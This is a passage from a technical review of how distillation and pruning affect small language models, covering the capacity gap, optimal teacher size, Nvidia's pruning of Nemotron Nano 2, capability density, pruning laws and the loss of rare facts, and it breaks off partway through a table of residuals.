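### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

Researchers call this the **capacity gap**, and knew of it from work on smaller language models before the scaling study. *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) summarises it as "large teacher, poor student". The paper's theory is that making the teacher more capable helps the student up to a point and then harms it, because the error in approximating the teacher grows with the difference between the two.

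Busbridge and colleagues show how this can happen in a simple mathematical setting, where each model is a weighted sum of fixed components and the total size of its weights is limited. In an invented example, the target is a sum of four components, each with a weight of 1, and the total size of a model's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) can be at most 1. A teacher that can use only two components gives each a weight of 0.71, and its distance from the target, calculated in the same way, is 1.47. A teacher that can use all four gives each a weight of 0.5, and its distance is 1.00.

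Suppose a student can use only the first two components. If it copies the weaker teacher, it also ends up 1.47 from the target. If it copies the better teacher, it learns weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and ends up 1.58 away. The better teacher puts half of its allowance into components the student can't use, so its weights on the usable ones are smaller. The student would have reached 1.47 if trained directly on the target, so it does worse by copying the better teacher than by having no teacher.

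Language models have no explicit limit of this sort, so the argument applies to them only by analogy. Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks trained on an artificial puzzle. As they made the teacher wider, the student improved and then got worse. The student also got worse when they kept the teacher's width fixed and trained the teacher on more data, so the gap between teacher and student isn't only a difference in size. The pattern appeared only when the puzzle mixed easy and hard cases for the student.

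In the language models, the mismatch between the teacher's and the student's probabilities grew steadily as the teacher improved. Busbridge and colleagues compared the confidence of 198-million-parameter students with that of their teachers and found that the students had the most trouble matching their teachers where the teachers were most confident.

Developers can avoid the gap by choosing a weaker teacher. Busbridge and colleagues also cite the older remedies of stopping the teacher's training early and distilling through a model of intermediate size.

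### The best size for a teacher

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposes that a student's size determines the size of its best teacher. To test this, the researchers pruned teachers of various sizes down to students of a given size, then distilled each student from the teacher it came from to see which teacher gave the best result. The best teacher's size was almost always proportional to the student's.

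Busbridge and colleagues treat this rule as a special case of their own law. If every teacher trains on the same number of tokens per parameter, a teacher's size determines its loss, so a rule about loss can be restated as a rule about size. With their fitted constants, the best teacher's size is nearly proportional to the student's when the student has unlimited text. The best teacher then has about 2.3 billion parameters for a 198-million-parameter student and about 10.5 billion for a 1-billion-parameter student, or 10 to 12 times the student's size.

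The rule fails for teachers trained on unusually large or small amounts of text, because their size no longer indicates their loss. In the pruning experiments, each student started from its own teacher's weights, so changing the teacher changed both the student's starting point and its target probabilities.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) compared teachers trained on 300 billion tokens and found that a relatively small one improved its student's benchmark accuracy the most. A 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with the same architecture as the student raised accuracy by 4.3%, compared with 3.5% for a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Training the large teachers for longer could make the student worse, but teachers no larger than the student became steadily more useful with more training.

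These results support the capacity gap but not the factor of 10, so the evidence that a best teacher exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. They also cast doubt on the claim that only the teacher's loss matters, because *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* attributes part of the problem to the difference in architecture between a large teacher and a small student. The two studies aren't directly comparable. One measured benchmark accuracy and tuned the mixture of teacher probabilities and ordinary text, while the other measured loss and used only the teacher's probabilities.

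### When ordinary training overtakes distillation

The next table gives the losses of the 198-million-parameter student for other amounts of text, calculated from the same constants.

| Training tokens | No teacher | Weak teacher (2.60) | Well-matched teacher (2.20) | Too-strong teacher (1.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2.79 | 2.71 | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| 32 billion | 2.56 | 2.62 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
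| 128 billion | 2.48 | 2.61 | 2.45 | 2.48 |
| 512 billion | 2.44 | 2.60 | 2.42 | 2.47 |
| Unlimited | 2.38 | 2.60 | 2.38 | 2.44 |

With 4 billion tokens, every teacher helps. The student has a residual of +0.08 with the weak teacher, +0.20 with the well-matched one and +0.25 with the strongest. With 512 billion tokens, the residuals are −0.17, +0.02 and −0.03, in the same order. The weak teacher's student then performs like an ordinary model with about 92 million parameters, less than half its actual size.

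Ordinary training overtakes distillation from the weak teacher at about 12 billion tokens and from the strongest one at about 130 billion. The second threshold is very uncertain, because the two loss curves are so close that a 1% error could move it by hundreds of billions of tokens. Distillation from the well-matched teacher keeps a small advantage that shrinks to nothing, because distillation changes how a student learns but, as Busbridge and colleagues note, not what a model of its size can represent.

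With a given teacher, a larger student falls behind ordinary training after fewer tokens. With the 2.20 teacher, a 1-billion-parameter student falls behind at roughly 75 billion tokens. In the experiments, the 198-million-parameter student did better with every teacher in the fixed-student set than with ordinary training, but the 1.82-billion-parameter student did better only with the teachers that had the largest training budget. When each student instead gets the best teacher for its size, distillation keeps its advantage for longer with larger students.

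The law shouldn't be applied to students trained on much less text than those in the study. With 100 million tokens from the strongest teacher, it predicts a loss of 2.57, barely higher than the 2.53 it predicts for 4 billion. A student trained on so little text would surely do much worse. The prediction is too low because the term for the amount of text, $B'/D_S^{\beta'}$, is tiny compared with the term for size, so more text lowers the predicted loss almost entirely through $\tilde L_S$. That effect nearly disappears when the teacher is far stronger than the student.

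A distilled model's residual from the scaling trend depends more on the number of training tokens and the choice of teacher than on distillation itself. A small student trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter normally has a small negative residual unless the developer chose the teacher well. A large negative residual in such a student may only mean that the teacher was weak.

All of this leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. When that is included, distillation at best catches up with ordinary training at very large amounts of compute. One passage in the study's appendix appears to contradict this. According to that passage, distilling a 10-billion-parameter student to a loss of 2.2 takes about half the compute of ordinary training, even with the teacher's training included. But according to the same appendix, distillation is always less efficient when the teacher's training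 is included, so the figure probably applies to the case where a teacher already exists.

### Reports of gains and losses from distillation

Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini models, Nvidia's Minitron models and Apple's models as cases where developers reported better results from distillation during pretraining than from ordinary training. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that distillation worsened phone-sized models with under a billion parameters.

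The distillation law could explain both outcomes. A developer who already has a large model does not need to train another as a teacher, and can choose among several sizes of teacher. Ordinary training catches up with distillation soonest for models with under a billion parameters. If a developer also uses the strongest teacher available, the capacity gap makes the student worse. But Busbridge and colleagues did not rerun any of these cases, so this explanation remains a guess. The Minitron models are also a poor test of distillation by itself, because their developers pruned them from a larger model and the students started with weights from that model.

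Shortcuts in computing the teacher's probabilities may also explain some of the differences. Storing the teacher's full probabilities for 2 trillion tokens would take about 260 petabytes in Busbridge and colleagues' setup, so developers often keep only a few. When Busbridge and colleagues kept only the 128 most likely tokens at each position, the student's loss rose by 0.11, several times the typical error of the law. Giving ordinary next-token prediction a weight of 30% in the training loss reduced this increase to less than 0.01. Gemma 3's developers instead sampled 256 tokens according to their probability, which may not raise the loss by the same amount.

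In computer vision, Beyer and colleagues (2022) found that distillation works best when it continues for a very long time, whereas in the language experiments, long training worked better without a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They note that the vision models were trained on the same images many times and had far fewer possible answers, while the language models were trained mostly on fresh text.

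### Benchmark scores and distillation after pretraining

The law predicts loss on web text. On common-sense and trivia benchmarks, the students' scores followed their loss closely. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, most of the models scored close to chance, so the study provides little evidence about whether loss predicts performance on exams or reasoning. The study also didn't test students trained on text that the teacher had generated.

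A distilled model's loss on the training text can improve while its other abilities decline. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* gives an example with a model pruned to half its teacher's size, which scored 40.3% on MMLU before distillation. When the researchers distilled it on direct answers for one task, it lost more general knowledge as they added training data. When the training text included worked reasoning, the model instead recovered some of its general knowledge.

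Distillation after pretraining may also follow different rules. Busbridge and colleagues found that forward KL worked clearly better than reverse KL in pretraining. A 546-million-parameter student reached a loss of 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. On-policy distillation usually minimises reverse KL. Its purpose is to pass on a skill, so loss on web text is the wrong measure of success.

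Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, studied this case with five models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train a teacher of each size, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They then used each teacher to train a student of each size, 25 pairs in all, and recorded each student's best score on held-out problems.

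The capacity gap appears here too, as the 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 40.8% with the 3-billion teacher, 39.0% with the 7-billion teacher and 37.7% with the 14-billion teacher. The largest students did better with every increase in teacher size. The 14-billion student rose from 77.7% with the smallest teacher to 87.3% with the largest. Whenever the student was larger than its teacher, its best score was higher than the teacher's.

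For teachers no larger than the student, Bao and colleagues fitted this formula:

$$1 - G_S = 0.97\; N_S^{-0.30}\; N_T^{0.27}\; (1 - G_T)^{0.95}$$

$G_S$ is the student's best score and $G_T$ is the teacher's score, both as fractions. $N_S$ and $N_T$ are their sizes in billions of parameters. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter student can learn from a teacher with either 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters, and both teachers score 70%. The formula predicts the student will reach about 81% with the smaller teacher and 71% with the larger one. In pretraining, by contrast, Busbridge and colleagues found that teachers with the same loss were interchangeable, whatever their size.

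The evidence for this difference is thin. Larger teachers nearly always scored higher in the main experiments, so Bao and colleagues could separate the effect of size from that of score only by adding five runs whose teachers were themselves distilled and scored unusually low for their size. They also ran each pairing only once. Still, when they fitted the formula without the largest students, it predicted those students' scores to within about 0.6 percentage points.

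The capacity gap didn't appear when *ForkLeft* (2026) distilled ordinary language models into diffusion language models, which can fill in several words at once instead of writing from left to right. A 4-billion-parameter student gained an average of 2.9 percentage points over ten tasks with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 4.9 points with a 30-billion-parameter one. The larger teacher was also better for an 8-billion-parameter student. These teachers may not have been strong enough to start making the student worse. The 30-billion-parameter teacher uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so its total size probably overstates the difference in capacity between it and the students.

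More training can also lower a student's score even as the student gets closer to its teacher. In the runs where accuracy fell after its peak, Bao and colleagues found that the student's answers kept improving by the teacher's measure. The decline was clearest with the smallest teacher. An evaluator who tests only the final version of such a student could therefore find a score below its earlier peak only because training ran too long.

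## Pruned models and the training they inherit

The student models used to fit the distillation law started from random weights. A pruned model starts from the weights of a larger parent, so it inherits much of the parent's training. This gives it a head start over a randomly initialized model of the same size. It also makes the distillation law hard to apply, because the law has no term for inherited training.

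### How Nvidia pruned Nemotron Nano 2

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes pruning in detail. Nvidia had trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens and wanted a version that would run on its A10G graphics card, which has about 22 GiB of memory. The original model's weights alone need 22.9 GiB.

The model has 62 layers: 6 attention layers, 28 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and 28 Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text so far. To decide which layers to remove, Nvidia took out one at a time and measured how much the model's logits changed. It removed the layer that made the least difference, then repeated the test on the rest. Repeating the test matters because two layers may do similar work, so that removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large one.

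Nvidia also made the remaining layers narrower. It ran 1,024 text samples through the model and recorded the outputs of each feed-forward neuron and each channel. A channel is one of the 5,120 numbers that the layers pass along for every token. Neurons and channels with small outputs got low scores. Nvidia scored the Mamba heads in a similar way but kept them all, because removing heads had hurt accuracy.

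These scores rank layers and neurons separately, so they don't show whether it is better to remove a layer or to narrow all of them. Hundreds of combinations would have fitted in memory, so Nvidia chose a few and retrained them briefly. After 6 billion tokens, versions with 52, 54 and 56 layers averaged 44.9%, 47.4% and 51.5% on reasoning tests. Nvidia settled on 56 layers and compared three widths. The best had 8.89 billion parameters, with 4,480 channels and 15,680 neurons per feed-forward layer instead of 20,480.

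In the last step, Nvidia retrained the model with forward KL as the only loss. For the base version, it used about 120 billion tokens after removing layers, 360 billion after narrowing the remaining ones, and 2.5 billion at the end to restore the model's ability to handle very long documents. The total is about 2.4% of the 20 trillion tokens used to train the parent. The table compares the retrained model with its parent and with Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size that Alibaba trained from scratch.

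| Benchmark (%) | Parent, 12B | Pruned, 9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 78.2 | 74.5 | 76.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.0 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| MMLU in eight other languages | 75.1 | 69.9 | 72.8 |
| GSM8K | 91.7 | 91.4 | 84.0 |
| MATH | 83.5 | 80.5 | 55.4 |
| AIME 2024, best of 32 attempts | 56.7 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 61.0 | 58.5 | 57.6 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 84.0 | 79.9 | 79.8 |

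The pruned model scores below its parent in every row and above Qwen3-8B in six of the eight. On MATH, its residual is about +25 when compared with models of its own size and −3 when compared with its parent.

Neither number isolates the effect of pruning. The parent was already 28 points ahead of Qwen3-8B on MATH, and Nvidia had trained it on a new 133-billion-token collection of mathematical web pages, so the pruned model's lead mostly reflects good training data. The parent also has a third more parameters than the pruned model, so it should score higher anyway. The large drop on AIME is based on only 30 problems, of which the parent solved 17 at least once and the pruned model solved 9.

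*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes the method Nvidia developed for its Minitron models. Nvidia cut a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion parameters and then to 4 billion, retraining after each cut. The resulting model's MMLU score was 12% higher than that of a model cut from 15 billion to 4 billion in one step. Retraining with a teacher also worked better than ordinary retraining at equal compute, even though running the teacher used part of that compute. In *Nemotron-H* (2025), Nvidia cut a 56-billion-parameter model to 47 billion and retrained it on only 63 billion tokens.

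Sheared LLaMA (Xia et al., 2024) prunes a model by training masks that switch off layers, heads and channels until the model reaches a preset size, according to *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu et al., 2026).

### Why the scaling law doesn't fit

The supervised scaling law takes a parameter count and a token count as inputs, and a pruned model has no single correct token count. Nvidia retrained the 9-billion-parameter base model on 0.48 trillion tokens, but its weights also reflect the parent's training on 20 trillion. With the same invented constants as before ($E$ = 1.8, $A$ = 250, $B$ = 400, α = β = 0.3 and γ = 1), the law predicts a loss of 2.18 for the smaller count and 2.10 for the larger. If the measured loss were 2.14, the residual would be +0.04 or −0.04, depending on which count was used.

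The smaller count leaves out the training inherited from the parent, and the larger one is right only if pruning destroyed nothing the parent had learned. *Ministral 3* describes Mistral's procedure as a kind of continued pretraining of the parent with pruning along the way, which would favour the larger count. The true equivalent amount of training probably lies between the two and depends on how much of the parent the developer removed.

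*P$^2$ Law* (2024) fits a scaling law to pruned models. It starts from the Chinchilla formula and adds two variables, the fraction of parameters removed and the parent model's loss before pruning. An outsider who doesn't know which model the developer pruned can't supply either number.

Shape is another problem. The developer of a new model can choose its depth and width to suit its size, but a pruned model's shape depends on its parent's and, in Nvidia's case, on the memory of one graphics card. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of shape without inherited weights. They used four structured pruning methods to derive four shapes, each with about 4.5 billion parameters, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They then trained a model of each shape from random weights on the same 250 billion tokens. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks ranged from 65.1% to 67.5%.

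### Pruned models against models trained from scratch

The same experiments provide the controlled comparison that Nvidia's table lacks. Xu and colleagues trained a parent model with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, removed half of the parameters in its layers, and retrained the pruned model on another 50 billion. They also trained two models of the same shape as the pruned one from random weights, one on the 50 billion retraining tokens and one on all 250 billion.

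| Method | What it removes | Pruned model (%) | Residual against 50B from scratch | Residual against 250B from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, depth | Layers | 64.4 | +3.7 | −1.8 |
| Minitron, width | Channels and neurons | 66.3 | +6.4 | −1.2 |
| Sheared LLaMA | Layers, channels and neurons | 65.9 | +7.5 | +0.6 |
| FLAP | Heads and neurons | 66.5 | +8.8 | +1.4 |
| Wanda, unstructured | Individual weights | 68.1 | +6.5 | +0.9 |

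Every pruned model beat the new model trained on the same 50 billion tokens. When the new model also trained on the parent's 200 billion tokens, it beat both Minitron versions. The other methods still led it by about a point, but another run might reverse that.

The leads of FLAP and Sheared LLaMA are also partly due to their shapes. Each beat a model of the same shape trained from scratch, but neither reached the 67.5% scored by the from-scratch model with the width-pruned Minitron's shape. A developer training from scratch would choose that better shape. Wanda scored 68.1%, higher than any of the models trained from scratch, but it only sets individual weights to zero and leaves the matrices at full size, so the pruned model runs little faster on ordinary hardware.

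A pruned model's advantage over a new model trained only on the retraining tokens shrinks as pruning becomes more severe. It almost vanished when Xu and colleagues removed 81% of the whole model's parameters, which left the depth-pruned version with 2 of its 32 layers. Longer retraining also narrowed the advantage, although the structured methods were still ahead in the longest runs, which used 500 billion tokens.

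These results probably understate the practical case for pruning. The parent was trained on only 200 billion tokens, whereas Meta trained the real Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, and few developers could afford to train a small new model on that much text. The comparison also leaves out the teacher that Nvidia and Mistral use in retraining.

### Capability density

One way to compare a pruned model with its parent while allowing for the difference in size is **capability density**, which Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define as

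$$\rho = \frac{\hat N(S)}{N}$$

$N$ is the model's actual number of parameters and $S$ is its score. Its effective size, $\hat N(S)$, is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score.

Suppose an 8-billion-parameter parent scores as well as a 16-billion-parameter reference model, and a 4-billion-parameter model pruned from it scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model. The parent's density is 2 and the pruned model's is 1.5. For its size, the pruned model is above the reference trend, where density is 1, but below a trend that keeps the parent's density at every size.

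Xiao and colleagues built the reference curve by training models of 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters on varying amounts of text and measuring their loss on benchmark answers. Effective sizes in the billions are therefore extrapolations. They used larger existing models to convert loss into scores, and set the reference model's training at 1 trillion tokens. The benchmarks cover exam questions, logic, mathematics and programming, so a gain in density may not extend to rare facts.

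Density rose from below 0.1 in the first Llama models, released in February 2023, to about 3 in the best models of 2024. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.

Most of the compressed models were less dense than their originals, contrary to the expectation that pruning would increase density by removing the least useful parts. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B were all less dense than Llama 3.1 8B, and Google's Gemma 2 2B was less dense than the 27-billion-parameter model that taught it. The one exception was Gemma 2 9B, which was denser than the same teacher.

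Xiao and colleagues suggest that the compressed models had too little training, but they did not test this. This explanation is plausible for the Minitron model. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) puts the retraining of its depth-pruned version at about 94 billion tokens, well under 1% of the tokens used to train Llama 3.1. Confirming the explanation would require retraining the same pruned model for much longer and checking whether its density approached the parent's.

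Part of the result may come from how density is defined, not from any harm done by compression. If a family of models trains on 15 trillion tokens and the reference models on 1 trillion, then under the scaling law the extra text lowers every member's loss by the same amount. A large reference model has to grow by a bigger factor than a small one to match that. With the invented constants above, ordinary models trained on 15 trillion tokens have a density of about 2.2 at 8 billion parameters and 1.5 at 1 billion. An ordinary 1-billion-parameter Llama might therefore also have been less dense than the 8-billion one. This effect can't explain Gemma 2 9B, which is denser than its larger teacher. A fair test would compare Llama 3.2 1B with a model of the same size trained from scratch by Meta on the same text.

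### What the pruning laws predict

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, predict how much of a model's score survives the cut itself, before any retraining. With $S$ for the score, their formula is

$$S = S_0\, P_0\, (1-r)^{\alpha}$$

$S_0$ is the score before pruning and $r$ is the fraction of parameters removed. The exponent α sets how fast the score falls, and $P_0$ is an offset that accounts for sudden changes under light pruning. Sengupta and colleagues fitted these constants to ten models of 1.3 to 30 billion parameters from the OPT, Llama and Phi-3 families. They removed between 10% and 90% of each model, using one method that removes individual weights, one that reduces width and one that removes layers. The next table gives the share of the original score that the fitted formula predicts.

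| Type of task | α | $P_0$ | 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 0.22 | 0.95 | 93% | 88% | 82% | 73% |
| Language modelling | 0.73 | 0.76 | 70% | 59% | 46% | 32% |
| Question answering | 2.42 | 1.45 | 112% | 61% | 27% | 8% |

Question answering stays level under light pruning and then collapses. Language modelling therefore declines first, and question answering falls below it after about a third of the parameters are gone. A power law can fit the question answering results only by starting too high, so its starting value of 112% doesn't reflect a real gain from pruning. Sengupta and colleagues advise removing less than 40% of the parameters if question answering matters, and consider removing 60% to 70% acceptable for reasoning.

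That advice overstates how well reasoning survives pruning. The five reasoning benchmarks offer two or four options per question, so guessing alone averages about 35%. The 7-billion-parameter Llama in the study scored 64% before pruning, so it could keep 55% of that score by guessing alone. The formula predicts that the model will keep 82% of its score at half size, but correcting for guessing lowers that figure to about 59%.

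The main study's evidence on question answering is also narrow, because it comes from one benchmark, CoQA, where the model reads a passage and answers questions about it in its own words. Sengupta and colleagues interpret the collapse as a loss of stored knowledge, but the passage contains the answers, so the model may instead have lost the ability to read it or to write a usable reply. They later pruned GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that sends each token through only some of its parts, and added a multiple-choice test, CommonsenseQA. The exponent was 3.53 for CoQA and only 0.52 for CommonsenseQA.

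The formula works best when the developer removes individual weights. For the method that removes layers, the fraction removed explains only about a fifth of the variation in average scores, because the scores also depend heavily on which layers it removes.

Pruning harms some models much more than others. When 20% of a model is removed, the fits for individual models predict that Llama 3.1 8B keeps 75% of its average score and Llama 3.2 3B only 46%. Meta had already pruned the 3B model, which may have removed the parts it could lose with little harm. But Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model of similar size that was not made by pruning, keeps only 59%, while the older OPT-2.7B keeps 78%. Sengupta and colleagues think that small modern models have little redundancy to begin with.

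Retraining can recover much of the predicted loss. Nvidia removed about 26% of its 12-billion-parameter model, and the formula predicts that a model cut by this much keeps 89% of its reasoning score. After retraining, the pruned model kept between 95% and 99% of its parent's score on the four reasoning benchmarks that both studies used. Sengupta and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models briefly on Wikipedia text, which improved the exponent for language modelling from 0.73 to 0.47 but barely changed the one for question answering.

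### Mathematics after the removal of layers

Multiple-choice reasoning also differs from reasoning in which the model must write out a solution. Shrestha and colleagues removed layers from three chat models, then retrained each on its unpruned version's solutions to GSM8K problems. This should have favoured recovery, since they tested the models on the same kind of problem. Pruning cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining raised it to only 51.5%. Qwen2.5 7B originally scored 89.4% and recovered to 65.2%, while Mistral 7B originally scored 46.1% and recovered to 11.3%.

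Pruning can harm short answers as well as long ones. Shrestha and colleagues also removed single layers and gave the models short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first token of the answer. Removing certain layers near the middle of Llama sharply reduced its accuracy. Removing some layers from the Qwen model caused bracket-matching errors in the code it wrote.

A longer retraining run may not repair this either. The depth-pruned Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B lost half of its layers and kept only 49% of the original GSM8K score, even after 94 billion tokens of distillation and further fine-tuning. Shrestha and colleagues treat this result as suggestive, because Nvidia's procedure differed from theirs in several ways. Nemotron Nano 2 lost only 6 of its 62 layers, had about five times as much retraining, and kept almost all of its parent's GSM8K score. The comparison can't show whether the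 lighter pruning or the additional retraining preserved that score.

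## Why rare facts are lost

The 3-billion-parameter Ministral kept its parent's skill at mathematics but lost many of its facts. Compression can make a model lose facts for two separate reasons. A small model has less room to store them, and distillation can give it too weak a training signal to learn even the facts it has room for.

These causes affect a student's distance from the scaling trend differently. All small models have limited capacity, so a student held back only by capacity should recall about as many facts as other models of its size, though it will still recall fewer than its teacher. If it recalls far fewer than other models of its size, the likelier causes are its training or its way of answering.

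### How many facts fit in a model

Researchers measure how much a language model can store by training it on invented facts or random sequences, whose information content they can calculate. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking a founding year from about 500 possibilities takes 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates of about 2 bits per parameter, by Allen-Zhu and a different Li, and about 3.6 bits, by Morris and colleagues. The table uses a rounded range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and assumes, for illustration, that a fact takes 50 bits, including the information that links it to the right person or place.

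| | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | 14 billion bits (1.75 GB) | 140 billion bits (17.5 GB) |
| Capacity at 4 bits per parameter | 28 billion bits (3.5 GB) | 280 billion bits (35 GB) |
| Facts of 50 bits each | 280 to 560 million | 2.8 to 5.6 billion |

These are upper limits because some parameters have to handle grammar and reasoning, and a model fills its capacity only if each fact appears many times in training. Li also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues (2024) that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

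If a 70-billion-parameter teacher has filled its capacity with facts, a 7-billion-parameter student can keep at most about a tenth of them, whatever method the developer uses. The student could store any one of these facts, but each takes up capacity that could hold something else from the training text. Storing a fact that occurs a thousand times lowers the training loss far more than storing one that occurs twice, so the rare facts are lost.

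### Rare facts and model size

Li tested how stored facts depend on size in released models, using 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easiest tier includes the capital of Norway. The fifth includes the founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine, and the seventh asks where the Bolshaya Khopa, a Russian river, ends. Most of the harder questions ask for details that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as a founding year or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li dropped 89 ambiguous questions and averaged the share of correct answers over the tiers. Across 93 open models of 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the scores lie close to a straight line:

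$$\text{score} = 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 15.9 points, and the line predicts 38% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 54% for a 70-billion one. Size explains 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). The larger model has room for ten times as many facts but gains only 16 points, because there are many more obscure facts than common ones.

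The loss varies by tier. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for four Llama models, two of which Meta made by pruning and distillation.

| Tier | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B (compressed) | Llama 3.2 1B (compressed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 99 | 97 | 95 | 87 |
| 2 | 99 | 96 | 88 | 60 |
| 3 | 81 | 51 | 31 | 13 |
| 4 | 57 | 26 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 22 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
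| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 (hardest) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Between the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models, accuracy falls by about 30 points in tiers 3 and 4. It falls by only 1 or 2 points in the easiest and hardest tiers, because both models can answer the easiest questions and neither can answer the hardest. A test of only very common or very obscure facts would therefore miss most of what a student has lost.

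The straight line is partly a product of the test's design. Li sorted the questions using six reference models of increasing size, and put each question in the tier of the smallest model that answered it. The five models with known sizes range from 0.5 billion to 1 trillion parameters, each roughly 4 to 15 times the size of the one before. Since every tier also has the same number of questions, the average score was bound to rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of size. But the design does not explain why the other 88 models lie so close to the line, or how scores changed over time.

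### No detectable gain over time

Developers have greatly increased models' capability density (effective size divided by actual size) on exams and reasoning tests. Li tested whether the same is true of facts by fitting scores to size and release date for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the effective size for facts had doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size would have gained about 1.3 points a month. The estimated gain is 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which isn't distinguishable from zero.

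On standard benchmarks, the gain at fixed size is larger when the questions need more reasoning. Li puts it at 2.0 points a month for the science questions of GPQA Diamond, 0.8 for MMLU-Pro and 0.6 for MMLU, but only 0.03 for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The SimpleQA figure is based on just 10 models.

The result rules out rapid progress in storing facts but not slow progress. The top of the confidence interval is about 4 points a year, almost as much as a model gains from doubling in size. Refusals could also hide a gain, because the test scores them the same as wrong answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, scored 60% when answering directly (15 points below the trend line) and 77% when the same weights were used with reasoning (2 points above it).

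*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is a preprint by a single author, Li, at the company Pine AI. Li discloses that an AI coding agent planned the work, ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li's direction. Two outside readers found that the scoring in an earlier version differed from its description, and Li then changed the scoring. The fit of 0.91 excludes models that refused unusually often or that later training had damaged. For the 100 models in the time analysis, size alone explains 81% of the variation. A second study, which used a different kind of fact, supports the general relationship with size.

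### The frequency of a topic

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether the references existed and whether details such as author and year were right, and another model judged their relevance. The researchers estimated how often each topic occurs in training text by counting the scholarly works about it in a public index. The counts range from 32 for school dropout prevention in rural areas to 8.6 million for energy.

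They fitted a curve to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

$P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of works on the topic and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Model size explains 42% of the variation between individual topics and models, and topic frequency explains another 18%. The table shows the formula's results for a common topic and a rare one.

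| Topic | Works | Quality at 7 billion | Quality at 70 billion | Share of quality kept by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.2 million | 24% | 58% | 41% |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 4% | 15% | 26% |

The smaller model loses a larger share of quality on the rare topic, but it loses more points on the common topic because the larger model scored higher there.

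Smith and colleagues found the same pattern within topics. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model. A larger model thus recalls the papers that a small model does, plus less famous ones.

One possible mechanism is interference. A model has to represent more facts than it has independent directions in its internal vectors, so the facts overlap. Smith and colleagues propose that a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal exceeds the interference from other facts. In their account, the signal grows with the number of mentions in training, and the interference falls as the model gets larger. They say their data fit this account but don't rule out others.

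Whether a model recalls a fact depends on how often that fact appears in its training data, not on how famous its subject is. For example, every article about a famous bridge includes its name, but few give the year it opened. Models named Li's most prominent places and institutions correctly 73% of the time but gave their founding years correctly only 47% of the time.

Matthew Smith, the first author of *Predictable Confabulations*, co-founded the service that checked the references. His co-authors compared its results with human judgements, excluding his own, and found 94% agreement. Every disagreement was a real paper that the service had failed to confirm, so the service shouldn't have inflated the scores. However, the study is observational, and nobody outside the developers can count how often a topic appeared in these models' training text.

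### Whether compressed models fall below the size trend

Both studies include models known to have been distilled or pruned. The next table gives their residuals in points, with those of four other models for comparison. For references, the residuals are measured from a straight line fitted to the 16 dense models' average scores. The line rises by 25.5 points per tenfold increase in model size.

| Model | How the developer made it | Residual on Li's questions | Residual on Smith and colleagues' references |
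|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Pruned and distilled | −2 | Line not valid |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Pruned and distilled | 0 | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B | Distilled | +1 | Not tested |
| Gemma 3 1B | Distilled | −4 | Not tested |
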